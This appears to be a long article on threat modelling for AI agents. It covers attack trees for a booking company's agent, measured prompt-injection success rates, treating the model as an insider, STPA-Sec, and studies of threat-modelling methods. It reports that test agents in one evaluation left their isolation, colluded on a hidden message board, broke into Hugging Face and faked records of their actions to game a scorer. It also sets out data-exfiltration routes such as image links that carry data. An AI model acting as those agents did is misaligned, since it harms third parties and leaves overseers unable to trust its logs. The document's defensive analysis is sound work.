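Each scenario then becomes the top of an attack tree, with two objectives directly below it that must both be met. To steal data, an attacker has to manipulate the model and get the data out. The second objective is an unauthorised action if the attacker wants to corrupt data, and a query that uses too many resources if the attacker wants to overload the database. Accidents have the same structure, with unexpected model behaviour in place of manipulation. For example, a wrong query harms the records only if it also runs and changes something.

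The analyst breaks each objective into techniques, and each technique into concrete routes through this particular system. A simplified tree for the theft of customer records looks like this:

- Manipulate the model, by any one of:
  - a support email
  - a Telegram message
  - a web page
  - a file in the workspace
- Get the data out, by any one of:
  - a shell command that contacts an outside server
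  - an email or chat message
  - an image link in the agent's Telegram reply, with the data hidden in the web address

A designer could easily miss the last route because the agent doesn't use any tool for sending. Telegram fetches the image automatically, and the request carries the data to the attacker's server. Drawing the tree for a real architecture helps the team find routes like this, because a general catalogue would list data theft as a risk but not mention that this chat app loads linked images by itself.

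### Why the score is a minimum of maxima

The analyst gives every route two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's capability with the skill that the route requires. It is High if the attacker is skilled enough, and one level lower for each level by which the attacker falls short. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the route still works with the current controls in place. MATRA combines the two as follows:

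| Capability fit | Residual likelihood Low | Residual likelihood Moderate | Residual likelihood High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

The rest is arithmetic, with Low counting as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3:

- likelihood of an objective = the highest likelihood among its routes
- likelihood of a scenario = the lowest likelihood among its objectives
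- risk score = likelihood × impact

The highest likelihood among the routes to an objective comes first because the attacker can choose the route. Closing the shell route achieves nothing if email works just as well. The lowest likelihood among the objectives comes next because the attacker needs all of them, so the hardest one limits the whole attack. If strangers can easily manipulate the model but almost never get anything out of the system, theft is unlikely. Likelihoods therefore don't add up at an AND node the way Schneier's costs do.

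Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, work out when it is legitimate to calculate from the bottom of a tree upwards. The rule for AND nodes must distribute over the rule for OR nodes, as multiplication does over addition. Minimum and maximum pass this test:

min(a, max(b, c)) = max(min(a, b), min(a, c))

The tree above has four ways in and three ways out, which makes twelve complete attacks. An analyst could score all twelve and take the most likely, but working up the tree gives the same answer with less effort. One of Mauw and Oostdijk's examples is the mirror image of MATRA's rule. In it, an attack requires as much skill as its hardest step, and the attacker picks the attack that requires the least skill.

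The rule is still only an approximation to probability, and it can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Two independent steps that each succeed half the time will both succeed a quarter of the time, but taking the minimum gives an estimate of a half. With five independent routes that each work 30% of the time, the attacker has an 83% chance that at least one will work, but taking the maximum gives only 30%. A team should therefore suspect that an objective with many Moderate routes may be rated too low.

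### Theft, corruption and overload

For theft of customer records, both objectives have a High likelihood in the default configuration and the impact is also High, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9. Putting the agent in a sandbox with no network access leaves the score at 9. The sandbox closes the shell route, but the message tool runs outside it and Telegram still fetches images, so the highest likelihood among the ways out is still High.

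Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the same gap as OpenClaw. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox for shell commands leaves other tools running directly on the user's computer, and any setup with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read.

Two more controls bring the score for theft down to 3. A recipient allow-list lets the agent send only to approved addresses, and output sanitising removes dangerous links from its replies. The sandbox has to stay on, or the shell route would reopen. The browser needs a limit too, since it also runs outside the sandbox and a web address can carry data out.

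In a support agent, the allow-list must include customers so that the agent can answer them. A malicious customer could therefore ask for other people's records and receive them at an approved address. The team would also need to restrict the agent to the records of the customer it is answering, ideally by enforcing this in the database itself.

The agent can corrupt the bookings without an attacker. In the example, the developer asks it to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid query but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it cancels paid bookings as well. Customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment program tries to refund them. Van hamme and colleagues rate such a model error as Moderate and the agent's ability to carry it out as High. The score multiplies the lower of these ratings, Moderate (2), by the High impact (3), which gives 6.

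Giving the agent a read-only database account reduces the score to 3, but it also stops the agent from doing what the developer asked. If the agent must change bookings, Van hamme and colleagues suggest running each change as a transaction, which the database can undo, and having a person confirm it before it becomes permanent. Even with a read-only account, the agent might log in with a more powerful one, because the workspace contains a file with the production database password. Someone would need to remove the file or change the password to prevent this.

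To cause an overload, a competitor hides an instruction in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent then runs a query that pairs every booking with every other. With 100,000 bookings, that makes ten billion pairs, and the website and payment program slow down or stop. The default score is 9. It falls to 3 with a time limit for each query, a check of the query's estimated workload before it runs, and a cap on the number of connections.

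A sandbox doesn't stop the agent from corrupting or overloading the database, because the agent needs access to it to do its work. The limits have to be in the database, or at least somewhere the agent can't alter them.

### Do the scores follow from the tables?

Not all of MATRA's published scores follow from its own rules. The overload scenario is scored 3, for example. The competitor in that scenario has moderate capability, so capability fit is High for any route that needs low or moderate skill. Writing a wasteful query surely needs no more skill than that, since people do it by accident. The query limits make the residual likelihood Low, but MATRA's table combines High fit and Low residual likelihood into Moderate, so the score should be 2 × 3 = 6. To get 3, the analyst would have to rate writing a wasteful query as highly skilled work.

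The reduced score for theft has the same problem. Once an attacker has manipulated an agent, getting it to send an email takes little skill, so the table gives 6 here as well.

The cell in the table is probably not a misprint, since NIST's own table also combines High with Low to give Moderate. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* criticises NIST's table because some combined likelihoods are higher than the likelihood of the attack, which is impossible. The institute promotes a rival method, but the objection is sound. It proposes multiplying the numerical ranges that the words represent. NIST's High covers 80 to 95 on a scale of 100, and Low covers 5 to 20. If these are percentages, the combined likelihood is between 4% and 19%, with a midpoint of 11.5%, which is Low.

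NIST states in a footnote that its likelihoods are scores, not likelihoods in the strict statistical sense. That may justify the table, but it doesn't help a team find out whether a control worked. A simpler fix is to take the lower of the two ratings. The attacker must be skilled enough and the controls must fail, so this is another AND node and should be rated the same way.

The table below compares the two rules for an attacker skilled enough to use every route. The impact stays at the published rating of High, and the likelihood of a model error cannot exceed its inherent rate, as in MATRA.

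| Scenario | Controls | Published score | With the combination table | With the lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | None | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Theft | Network sandbox | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Theft | Sandbox, allow-list and sanitising | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Corruption | None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Corruption | Read-only role | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Overload | None | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Overload | Query limits | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The corruption scenario shows why the lower rating is better. With the combination table, the risk of writing the wrong data to the database would be rated the same even if the account had no write access.

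The score for accidental corruption of the database contains a separate error. It uses an impact of High, but Van hamme and colleagues' impact matrix rates accidental corruption as Moderate and deliberate corruption as High. With Moderate, the score would fall from 4 to 2 instead of from 6 to 3. High is arguably the better rating for a mass cancellation of paid bookings, and if so, the matrix needs correcting.

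This could change when the developer stops working on a scenario, if the rule is to continue while it scores 6 or more, but not which controls the developer should choose. No control on likelihood can bring a High-impact scenario below 3. To go lower, the developer has to reduce the impact, for instance by giving the agent a separate copy of the database without customers' names. A heavy query would then slow down only the copy.

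### Limit the agent's actions or filter its input?

In all three scenarios, the successful controls act on what the agent can do. Van hamme and colleagues found no applicable control for the injection routes in the overload tree and left them at High. By the minimum rule, a filter that reliably stopped injected instructions would work as well against an attacker as controls on what the agent can do, but it would not prevent the accidental cancellation, where the instruction came from the developer.

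Reliable filters are also hard to build, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites a joint test in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 recently proposed defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. By contrast, designers can list the ways out of a system, because they chose them.

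In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw on a real server with test accounts for email and chat, and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They tried 169 attacks on each of five language models and counted an attack as successful only if it achieved its harmful goal, such as forwarding a summary of the inbox to a stranger.

| Where the attacker's content appeared | Attacks per model | Success rate, lowest to highest model |
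|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% for all five |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% to 100% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% to 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% to 20% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% to 20% |

The choice of model matters a good deal for email, where Claude Opus 4.6 did best and GPT-5.3-Codex worst. Newer models have since replaced both. The choice made no difference for group chat, because OpenClaw's software passed messages from anyone in the group to the model with the same label as the owner's instructions. It labelled emails and web pages as tool output. The developer in MATRA's example could avoid this problem by keeping the agent out of group chats. In the repository attacks, the harmful behaviour was in code that ran when the agent installed or imported it, so a filter for suspicious instructions would not have caught it.

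Zhao and colleagues then added two layers of defence. The first checks the input for known injection patterns, and the second checks every tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27% to zero. The second layer rarely interfered with a set of ordinary tasks, sending 8 of 899 tool calls to a person and blocking one.

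This is encouraging, but Zhao and colleagues wrote the rules with these attacks in mind and tested the rules with only one model. They also warn that a company with more sensitive resources, and therefore more rules, might see more interruptions. They tested the two layers together, so it's unclear how much the input filter contributed. The second layer made all the decisions about tool calls, though it used the filter's warnings as evidence.

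Limits on actions can't stop harm done through permitted actions, such as a false answer to a customer, and they make the agent less useful. Filtering input and choosing a resistant model still help, because both reduce the number of attacks that reach the limits. But a team with time for only one of these measures should probably start with the limits. They are also easier to turn into assessment criteria, since an assessor can try to send an email to an unapproved address and check whether it is blocked.

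### How far to trust the numbers

All the ratings in MATRA are expert judgements, and the measurements suggest how uncertain they are. Van hamme and colleagues rate the injection routes as High, but for email, Zhao and colleagues measured success rates of 2% to 20%, which would be Low or Very Low on NIST's scale, again reading it as percentages. Both the rating and the measurements can be right, because an attacker can try again. If each email independently had a 2% chance of success, 50 emails would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Attempts with the same wording are not really independent, but the attacker can vary the wording. A team therefore has to decide and record whether its likelihoods refer to one attempt or to a year of attempts.

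The same applies to accidents. On NIST's scale, an accident is Moderate if it happens one to ten times a year and High if it happens ten to a hundred times. Suppose the developer asks for five bulk changes to the bookings each week, or 260 a year. If the agent gets 2% of them badly wrong, that is about five accidents a year, which is Moderate. At 5% it is 13, which is High, and the default score for corruption would rise from 6 to 9. Because there are only three levels, most changes in the error rate leave the score the same, but even a small change can raise or lower it substantially if it crosses a threshold.

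OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which the project's community maintains, covers the same agent and also rates indirect prompt injection as highly likely. Its scoring is less consistent than MATRA's. Two threats with Medium likelihood and Critical impact have different risk levels, one Critical and the other High. Two threats with High likelihood and Medium impact also have different risk levels. The document doesn't explain these differences, though the community may have good reasons for them.

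The document also covers only adversarial threats to the platform in general, so it includes neither the accidental cancellation nor the booking database. Its diagram labels the container-based Docker sandbox as the "default", which presumably means the default type of sandbox, since sandboxing is off until someone enables it. A developer who copied the diagram could easily assume that the sandbox is running when it isn't.

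MATRA's case study covers one agent in one invented company, and its scores may not apply even to closely related agents. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports an overall attack success rate of 19% for OpenClaw and between 16% and 55% for five variants. Early stages of an attack, such as exploring the system, generally succeeded more often than later ones, such as getting data out. A team can reuse the structure of MATRA's trees for a similar agent but should rate the routes again.

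The scores also treat each scenario separately, although one attack can make another possible. The allow-list that reduces the risk of theft is presumably a setting, and weakening security settings is a separate scenario. An attacker who first gets the agent to add an address to the list can then steal the records by email, so the score of 3 no longer applies. An instruction planted in the agent's memory could also take effect days later, when only the developer is talking to it.

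The analyst can catch some of these combinations by asking, for every control that lowered a score, which other scenario could disable it. In this deployment, the allow-list, the query limits and the database passwords need to be stored where the agent can't change them, and the agent shouldn't be able to read the passwords either. Schneier recommends giving a finished tree to someone else to add what is missing, and repeating this over several months if necessary.

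## Should the model itself count as a source of threats?

Classical threat models put the adversary outside the system or among its staff. The booking company's four threat sources, three outsiders and accidents, follow this pattern. The list includes the language model only as something that outsiders manipulate or that makes mistakes. It leaves out the possibility that the agent, with no outsider involved, uses its shell and database access in ways the developer has forbidden.

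### Component, deputy or insider

Engineers have long experience with components that fail. If they treat the model as one, they can measure its error rate, put a check after it and work out how often both will fail together. This approach is useful even when the model doesn't malfunction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI may operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard. Treating the model as a component also keeps responsibility with the people who built and deployed the system.

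The NCSC's comparison to a confused deputy fits prompt injection better, because the agent has the authority, a stranger supplies the intention, and neither could do the damage alone. The comparison also suggests a remedy, which is to give each request only the permissions of the person it came from. A customer's email then can't make the agent do anything the customer isn't allowed to do.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, his reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker, not that models are malicious. Companies can't tie a model's behaviour to its weights or training data the way engineers could trace a fault in traditional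 software to a specific piece of code. A provider's assurance doesn't relieve companies of responsibility either.

Companies already manage powerful insiders by establishing their identity, limiting their privileges, logging their activity and containing them. Nadella wants models managed the same way, with controls outside the model. No model should check its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

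The component and deputy views already cover mistakes and compromise. A stronger version of the insider view adds an agent that acts against its instructions without any attacker, and keeps looking for a way past whatever stops it. This persistence matters when controls are layered. If two controls each fail 1% of the time, independently, a random error gets past both about once in 10,000 tries. An agent that can work on one control at a time and keep its progress needs an average of 200 tries, 100 for each control.

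| View of the model | Added to the diagram | Added to the threat sources |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A check on the model's output, and a way to correct errors | Model error, rated by how often it happens |
| Confused deputy | For each arrow into the model, who can write to it; for each arrow out, whose permissions the action uses | Everyone who can write text that the model reads, including other agents |
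| Insider | A trust boundary around the model, with its permissions, logs and off switch on the other side | The model itself, rated by its capability and access |

Treating the model as an insider would change the attack trees in the booking company's threat model. For an accident, the analyst checks whether a mistaken query would run, but for an insider, the analyst has to check whether any route is open, because the agent will search for one. An agent is unlikely to pick up the production password from the workspace file by mistake, but it might if it were looking for a way around its read-only account.

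### Starting from the unsafe action

A team can avoid choosing between these views by starting from the harmful action instead of the actor. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method, works this way, and STPA-Sec extends it to attacks. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) applies STPA-Sec to an imagined swarm of drones that patrols a military base. An AI agent directs the drones, a computer vision model examines the sensor data, and one person supervises the swarm.

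1. Losses. The team lists the outcomes it must prevent. Here they are injury or death, loss of equipment, failure to defend the base, and loss of sensitive information.
2. Hazards. These are states of the system that can lead to a loss. One is that the system doesn't detect hostile activity, which could leave the base undefended.
3. Control structure. The team draws who commands what, and what feedback comes back. The operator tells the agent what to do, the agent sends commands towards the drones' flight controls, and positions and alerts travel back up. A data flow diagram shows where information goes, whereas this one shows who is in control of what.
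4. Unsafe control actions. For each command or signal, analysts usually ask what happens if it is missing, unwanted, badly timed or cut short. One answer here is that a drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present.
5. Scenarios. The team works out what could cause the unsafe action, by accident or by attack.

Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks that might prevent the alert. Intruders could disguise themselves as friendly forces, but this fails because the system identifies friendly forces by special tags. They could wear patterns that confuse the vision model, and only a practical test could show whether the planned defences would work. Or they could create something ambiguous elsewhere so that the drone would leave its route to investigate. This attack succeeds because the defenders had planned nothing against it.

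Other causes involve no attacker. Fog might hide the intruder, or a stray dog might draw the drone away. If training had penalised the agent for false alarms, it might withhold doubtful alerts.

According to Walsh and colleagues, accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in malicious intent, so one fix may prevent both. For example, sending a second drone to cover the gap whenever the first leaves its route would work against both the dog and the decoy. It wouldn't help if the agent held back alerts, because the same agent directs both drones. In that case, the vision model's detections would also have to go directly to the operator, bypassing the agent. The insider view therefore adds one more scenario under an unsafe action the team has already listed, and sometimes one more control.

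Walsh and colleagues tried the method in a wargame between a team of defenders and a team of attackers with incomplete knowledge of the system. The attackers proposed 21 attacks, ten of which the defenders had anticipated. Ten of the 21 succeeded at least partially, including three that succeeded fully. The defenders also missed one hazard the attackers had identified, that a drone becomes uncontrollable. This was a single exercise and no team used a different method, so it doesn't show whether STPA-Sec finds more than STRIDE would.

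### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on its servers and obtained some private data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for the evaluation group METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

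The main design assumption that failed was isolation. OpenAI had assumed both that these agents couldn't reach the internet and that they couldn't reach each other. Designers can easily overlook the second assumption because a diagram of a single test run shows no other agents. The team will notice it only if they draw several runs side by side, along with everything the runs share.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report reveal other assumptions that turned out to be wrong:

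- Internal tests need fewer safeguards than products. OpenAI had not applied its production safeguards to these tests. It later found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production software and instructions.
- An agent with an impossible task will give up. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
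- Staff will recognise an early warning. One team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed two days later.
- Sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the end of this assumption the "central threat-model implication".

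OpenAI was also slow to find out. It connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A month earlier, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) had applied STPA and two other methods to a coding agent at a generic AI company, and found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise valid controls ineffective.

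The explanation of why the safeguards failed comes from OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess the safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Each view of the model explains part of what happened. OpenAI found that its training had reinforced some forms of cheating, which is a fault in how OpenAI made the component. One agent acted much like a confused deputy. It hesitated because it doubted that it was allowed to attack Hugging Face, then continued when another agent posted "GO". The insider view fits the agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly took part, though some other agents refused.

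The incident also complicates Nadella's advice, because the agents got past controls that were already outside the model. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective, so that attackers have to defeat them all at once. In the earlier arithmetic, this requirement raises the number of tries from 200 to 10,000. A team can get closer to the higher figure by stopping an agent after a few failed attempts, before it can build on them.

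### Does a threat source need a motive?

Many people will object that the insider view attributes motives to software. The word "insider" suggests a resentful employee, but a model has no salary to lose and no fear of prosecution, so much of what companies know about deterring staff doesn't apply. The word can also shift blame onto the software and away from the company that left out the safeguards. The July agents don't seem to have been malicious. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and a Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

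A threat model can count an AI model as a source of threats even if the AI has no motives, because its behaviour only has to be possible and harmful. NIST, for example, lists fires and floods as threat sources.

Motives would also have been a poor guide in July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. It didn't, so the attack didn't raise their scores. An analyst could hardly have predicted this motive, but could have asked what a capable hacking agent might do if it reached the internet. MATRA's rule of leaving out sources without a credible motive could easily have removed this threat from the list, so teams shouldn't apply it to the model.

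Without motives, though, it is harder to decide which threats are likely, and a list of everything a capable agent could do has no obvious end. The best substitute is probably a record of what similar agents have done. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task and what it did to avoid detection. A team can use such records without deciding whether models have motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR does want investigators to ask about "motives", in quotation marks, and how they arose from training and deployment. The answers should help developers, who can change the training, more than companies that only buy access to a model.

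The choice of view matters most for concealment. An ordinary faulty component doesn't try to hide its faults, so a team that thinks only of faults may store the logs where the agent can alter them. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 96 contained faked records of the agents' actions. All the fakes they noticed were small tests, and they seem to have been aimed at the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts. A false log can mislead a human investigator even if it was aimed only at a scorer.

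The component view is enough for the receipt reader, which has no tools and doesn't pursue a task over many steps. The booking company's agent has tools and pursues tasks over many steps, so the developer should add it to the list as a fifth threat source.

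## How well does threat modelling work?

Few researchers have tested threat modelling methods on a working AI system. For *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues screened 337 papers, kept eight that described suitable methods, and tried three of those methods on software much like the booking company's support agent. The software reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes each customer a tailored market report, using language models for part of the work.

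The system's data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The researchers analysed only the 4 processes that use AI and the 11 flows into and out of them. The first method, a framework for AI-as-a-service, lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets. The second, ADMIn, starts from a list of known attacks. The third, ThreatFinderAI, is a software tool that suggests threats from MITRE ATLAS and an OWASP collection after the user adds AI assets, such as prompts and pre-trained models, to the diagram.

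Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the results with OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which applied to this system. The AI-as-a-service framework covered three: disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning, and unbounded consumption, where oversized or malicious inputs use up computing resources. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same three plus prompt injection. No method found any threats in the other five: supply chain vulnerabilities, improper output handling, excessive agency, misinformation, and leakage of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

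The methods may differ on prompt injection partly because they use different labels. The AI-as-a-service framework includes evasion, which the NCSC takes to cover prompt injection. If evasion is counted that way, all three methods would tie at four. Starting from assets rather than attacks seems to have made little difference.

The gaps that all three methods share are more worrying. Most of the missed categories concern where the model came from, what it is allowed to do and what happens to its output. In the booking company's threat model, the controls that lowered the risk were mostly limits on what the agent could do. A team relying on any of the three methods might never have considered those controls.

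Some of the gaps could come from the test itself. A false market report causes harm when somebody acts on it, which happens outside the four processes. The researchers also left a category blank unless a threat clearly matched it.

Seven of the company's developers then read a report that described the methods, the threats each had found in their system, and the OWASP coverage, and rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including the effort of regular use. The developers had not used any of the methods, so they could only guess at the effort, and they had seen the coverage results before rating.

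They could better judge whether the threats were new to them. One developer wrote about data leaking through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The survey suggests that even incomplete lists can help a team without AI security expertise. It can't show whether the team would still use any of the methods six months later.

### How much do people miss with STRIDE?

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) provides the most detailed figures on STRIDE. It reports on 57 master's students who worked in teams of three to five to analyse the design of a newspaper's online publishing system. The students had attended three lectures of two and a half hours each, more training than most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly got. Two security experts checked the threats reported by the ten teams from the first two years.

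| | Average of ten teams | Team with most correct threats | Team with fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 21 | 53 | 8 |
| Missed threats | 39 | 2 | 52 |
| Wrong threats | 5 | 15 | 7 |

The teams found 36% of the threats on average, but one exceptional team raised that figure, and the median team found only about a quarter. An average team spent 25 person-hours on the work and found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls and found 31% of the threats, at 0.5 per hour.

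The hours a team worked had no clear relation to the number of correct threats it found. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that considered the search for threats harder tended to find more of them.

These percentages depend on how the experts counted. They took a catalogue of threats from a Microsoft book, decided which ones applied, and counted an applicable threat as missed if a team left it out. A reported threat was correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, so the study measured how thoroughly students worked through a known list. A real threat outside that list would have earned no credit, which matters for AI systems because new kinds of attack keep appearing.

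There was also some evidence of a benefit. The third-year teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Before, they assumed that the system would have some way to check who its users were. Afterwards, they asked for sessions that expire, protected transmission of passwords, and monitoring for attempts to guess them. With no comparison group, we can't tell how much of this came from STRIDE and how much from looking at the same system a second time.

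Drawing the diagram takes up part of the time. To test whether data flow diagrams help, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students in two countries a list that mixed real threats with invented ones. The students considered data flow diagrams more useful when they also had sequence diagrams, which show the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. But adding a data flow diagram to a sequence diagram did not significantly affect how well they told real threats from invented ones.

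This suggests that a reviewer who receives a threat list and a diagram may need more than the diagram to judge the list. It isn't a reason for teams to stop drawing diagrams. The students were checking other people's threats against other people's diagrams, whereas the designers in the sales service example noticed the missing readers of the database while drawing their own.

### A field study in New York

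Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, in *The Battle for New York* (2018), studied threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. They surveyed staff, gave them an hour of training, and held individual sessions with them. They surveyed the staff again after the training and after 30 days, and analysed the results after 120 days.

Threat modelling made the participants more confident in their ability. Stevens and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 regularly used it in their daily work after 30 days, though TechBeacon says 23. TechBeacon also reports that in the first four months Cyber Command blocked an additional 541 intrusion attempts, caught attempts to hijack five privileged accounts, and found three server vulnerabilities.

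The continued use is encouraging, because busy staff tend to drop methods that don't help them. The security results are harder to interpret. All 25 participants had the training, so we don't know what a similar group without it would have achieved, and the number of blocked intrusions also depends on how many attackers tried. The three server flaws are stronger evidence, although an ordinary scan might have found them too.

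These participants were also defending systems that already existed. Their results suggest that an hour's training can change how security staff work, but they don't show that threat modelling a new design makes the system safer.

### Are early fixes really cheaper?

Advocates often justify threat modelling at the design stage by its savings. For example, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) describes it as finding threats "before implementation defects become costly to fix". Many software engineers believe that a problem takes much more effort to fix the longer it stays in the system.

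Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017) tested this belief in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, using records from 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. They found that fixing an issue in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than fixing it soon after it arose. They suggested that delay might have made issues harder to fix in the past, and might still do so in certain kinds of project.

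The study gives good reason to distrust any fixed multiplier, such as the claim that a late fix costs a hundred times as much as an early one. But the projects all followed the Team Software Process, in which developers log the time they spend on each defect, and such disciplined teams may be unusually good at keeping late fixes quick. The researchers also measured the effort of making the fix, not the harm a flaw does before it is fixed. Most of the recorded issues are ordinary defects, so the findings may not apply well to the few design decisions that many other parts of a system depend on.

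Some design decisions for an AI system are probably much harder to change later than others. Switching the booking company's agent to a read-only database account is a small job at any time, if nothing relies on its ability to write. Removing poisoned records from a trained model may require retraining. A team with little time at the design stage should therefore start with the decisions hardest to reverse, such as the choice of training data, and can leave some settings until later.

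The student figures give a rough idea of how much time threat modelling needs to save. An average team spent 25 person-hours and found 21 correct threats, or about 1.2 hours per threat. If only one threat in ten leads to a change that the team would otherwise have made later, each of those changes has to save about 12 hours to make up for the time spent. That is plausible for a redesigned interface but not for a changed setting. Preventing one serious breach would change the calculation completely, but none of these studies can show how often that happens.

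### Threat models written with language models

Because threat modelling takes a lot of expert time, several groups have used language models for part of the work. In most of their tools, the user supplies a diagram or description of the system, the software looks up relevant passages in threat catalogues, and the model uses both to list threats.

*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposed a tool of this kind for applications that contain language models. The tool also draws on design documents and earlier threat models, then checks the quality of its own output. In a first trial with ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, the model's response to a vague request was a question about which framework to use. Adamov and colleagues developed the tool and later tested it with GPT-5.

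*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) combines LINDDUN, an established set of seven privacy threat categories, with a collection of privacy attacks on models. The tool goes through the diagram one data flow at a time. For each flow, it retrieves the seven most relevant passages and prompts a language model to name and explain the privacy threats.

FRAME ranks known attacks on machine-learned models. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, have the system's owner complete a questionnaire about the system, a particular attacker and the harm that different failures would do. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system and later describes the top five attacks as scenarios. A formula produces the ranking itself, using success rates from published research:

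- likelihood by digital or physical means = feasibility × published success rate
- overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)
- risk = overall likelihood × impact × 10, up to a maximum of 10

If an attack can happen by two independent means, each with a 30% likelihood, the formula gives an overall likelihood of 51%. MATRA's rule of taking the highest gives 30%, which is an underestimate. But a published success rate measures how often an attack works in an experiment, not how often anyone will try it. The rates were extracted from papers by language models, whose accuracy score averaged 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records.

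Each tool's evaluators compared it with something different:

| Tool | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ThreatFinderAI | Nine OWASP categories | Covered four |
| ThreMoLIA | 70 known vulnerabilities in two practice applications | Covered 65 at best; Microsoft's tool covered 39 |
| PriMod4AI | Another language-model tool | Repeated 78% to 85% of that tool's findings |
| PriMod4AI | Its own results with a second language model | The two models agreed on 78% of threats for one system and 71.5% for the other |
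| FRAME | The opinions of system owners and three experts | The experts rated its accuracy 9 out of 10 in the main case |

ThreMoLIA's result is the most informative because it was tested on applications with actual vulnerabilities. These applications are deliberately insecure so that people can practise security testing on them. ThreMoLIA and Microsoft's tool received only diagrams and descriptions, and an expert then judged which vulnerabilities the tools' threats covered. In one application, ThreMoLIA covered all ten vulnerabilities in the AI customer support, while Microsoft's tool covered none. Of that application's other 53 vulnerabilities, ThreMoLIA covered 48 and Microsoft's tool covered 35.

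The test favoured ThreMoLIA in other ways, though. Its best score for that application came from merging two sets of results, whereas Microsoft's tool ran once. The scoring didn't penalise irrelevant threats, so a long, vague list could have scored well. The applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise the design.

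Agreement between PriMod4AI's two models is weaker evidence of quality, since both could make the same mistakes. Savaliya and colleagues also matched threats loosely, treating two names as the same threat if shared words made up more than a fifth of the distinct words across both names. By that rule, "model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" would match, although one reveals personal data and the other copies the model.

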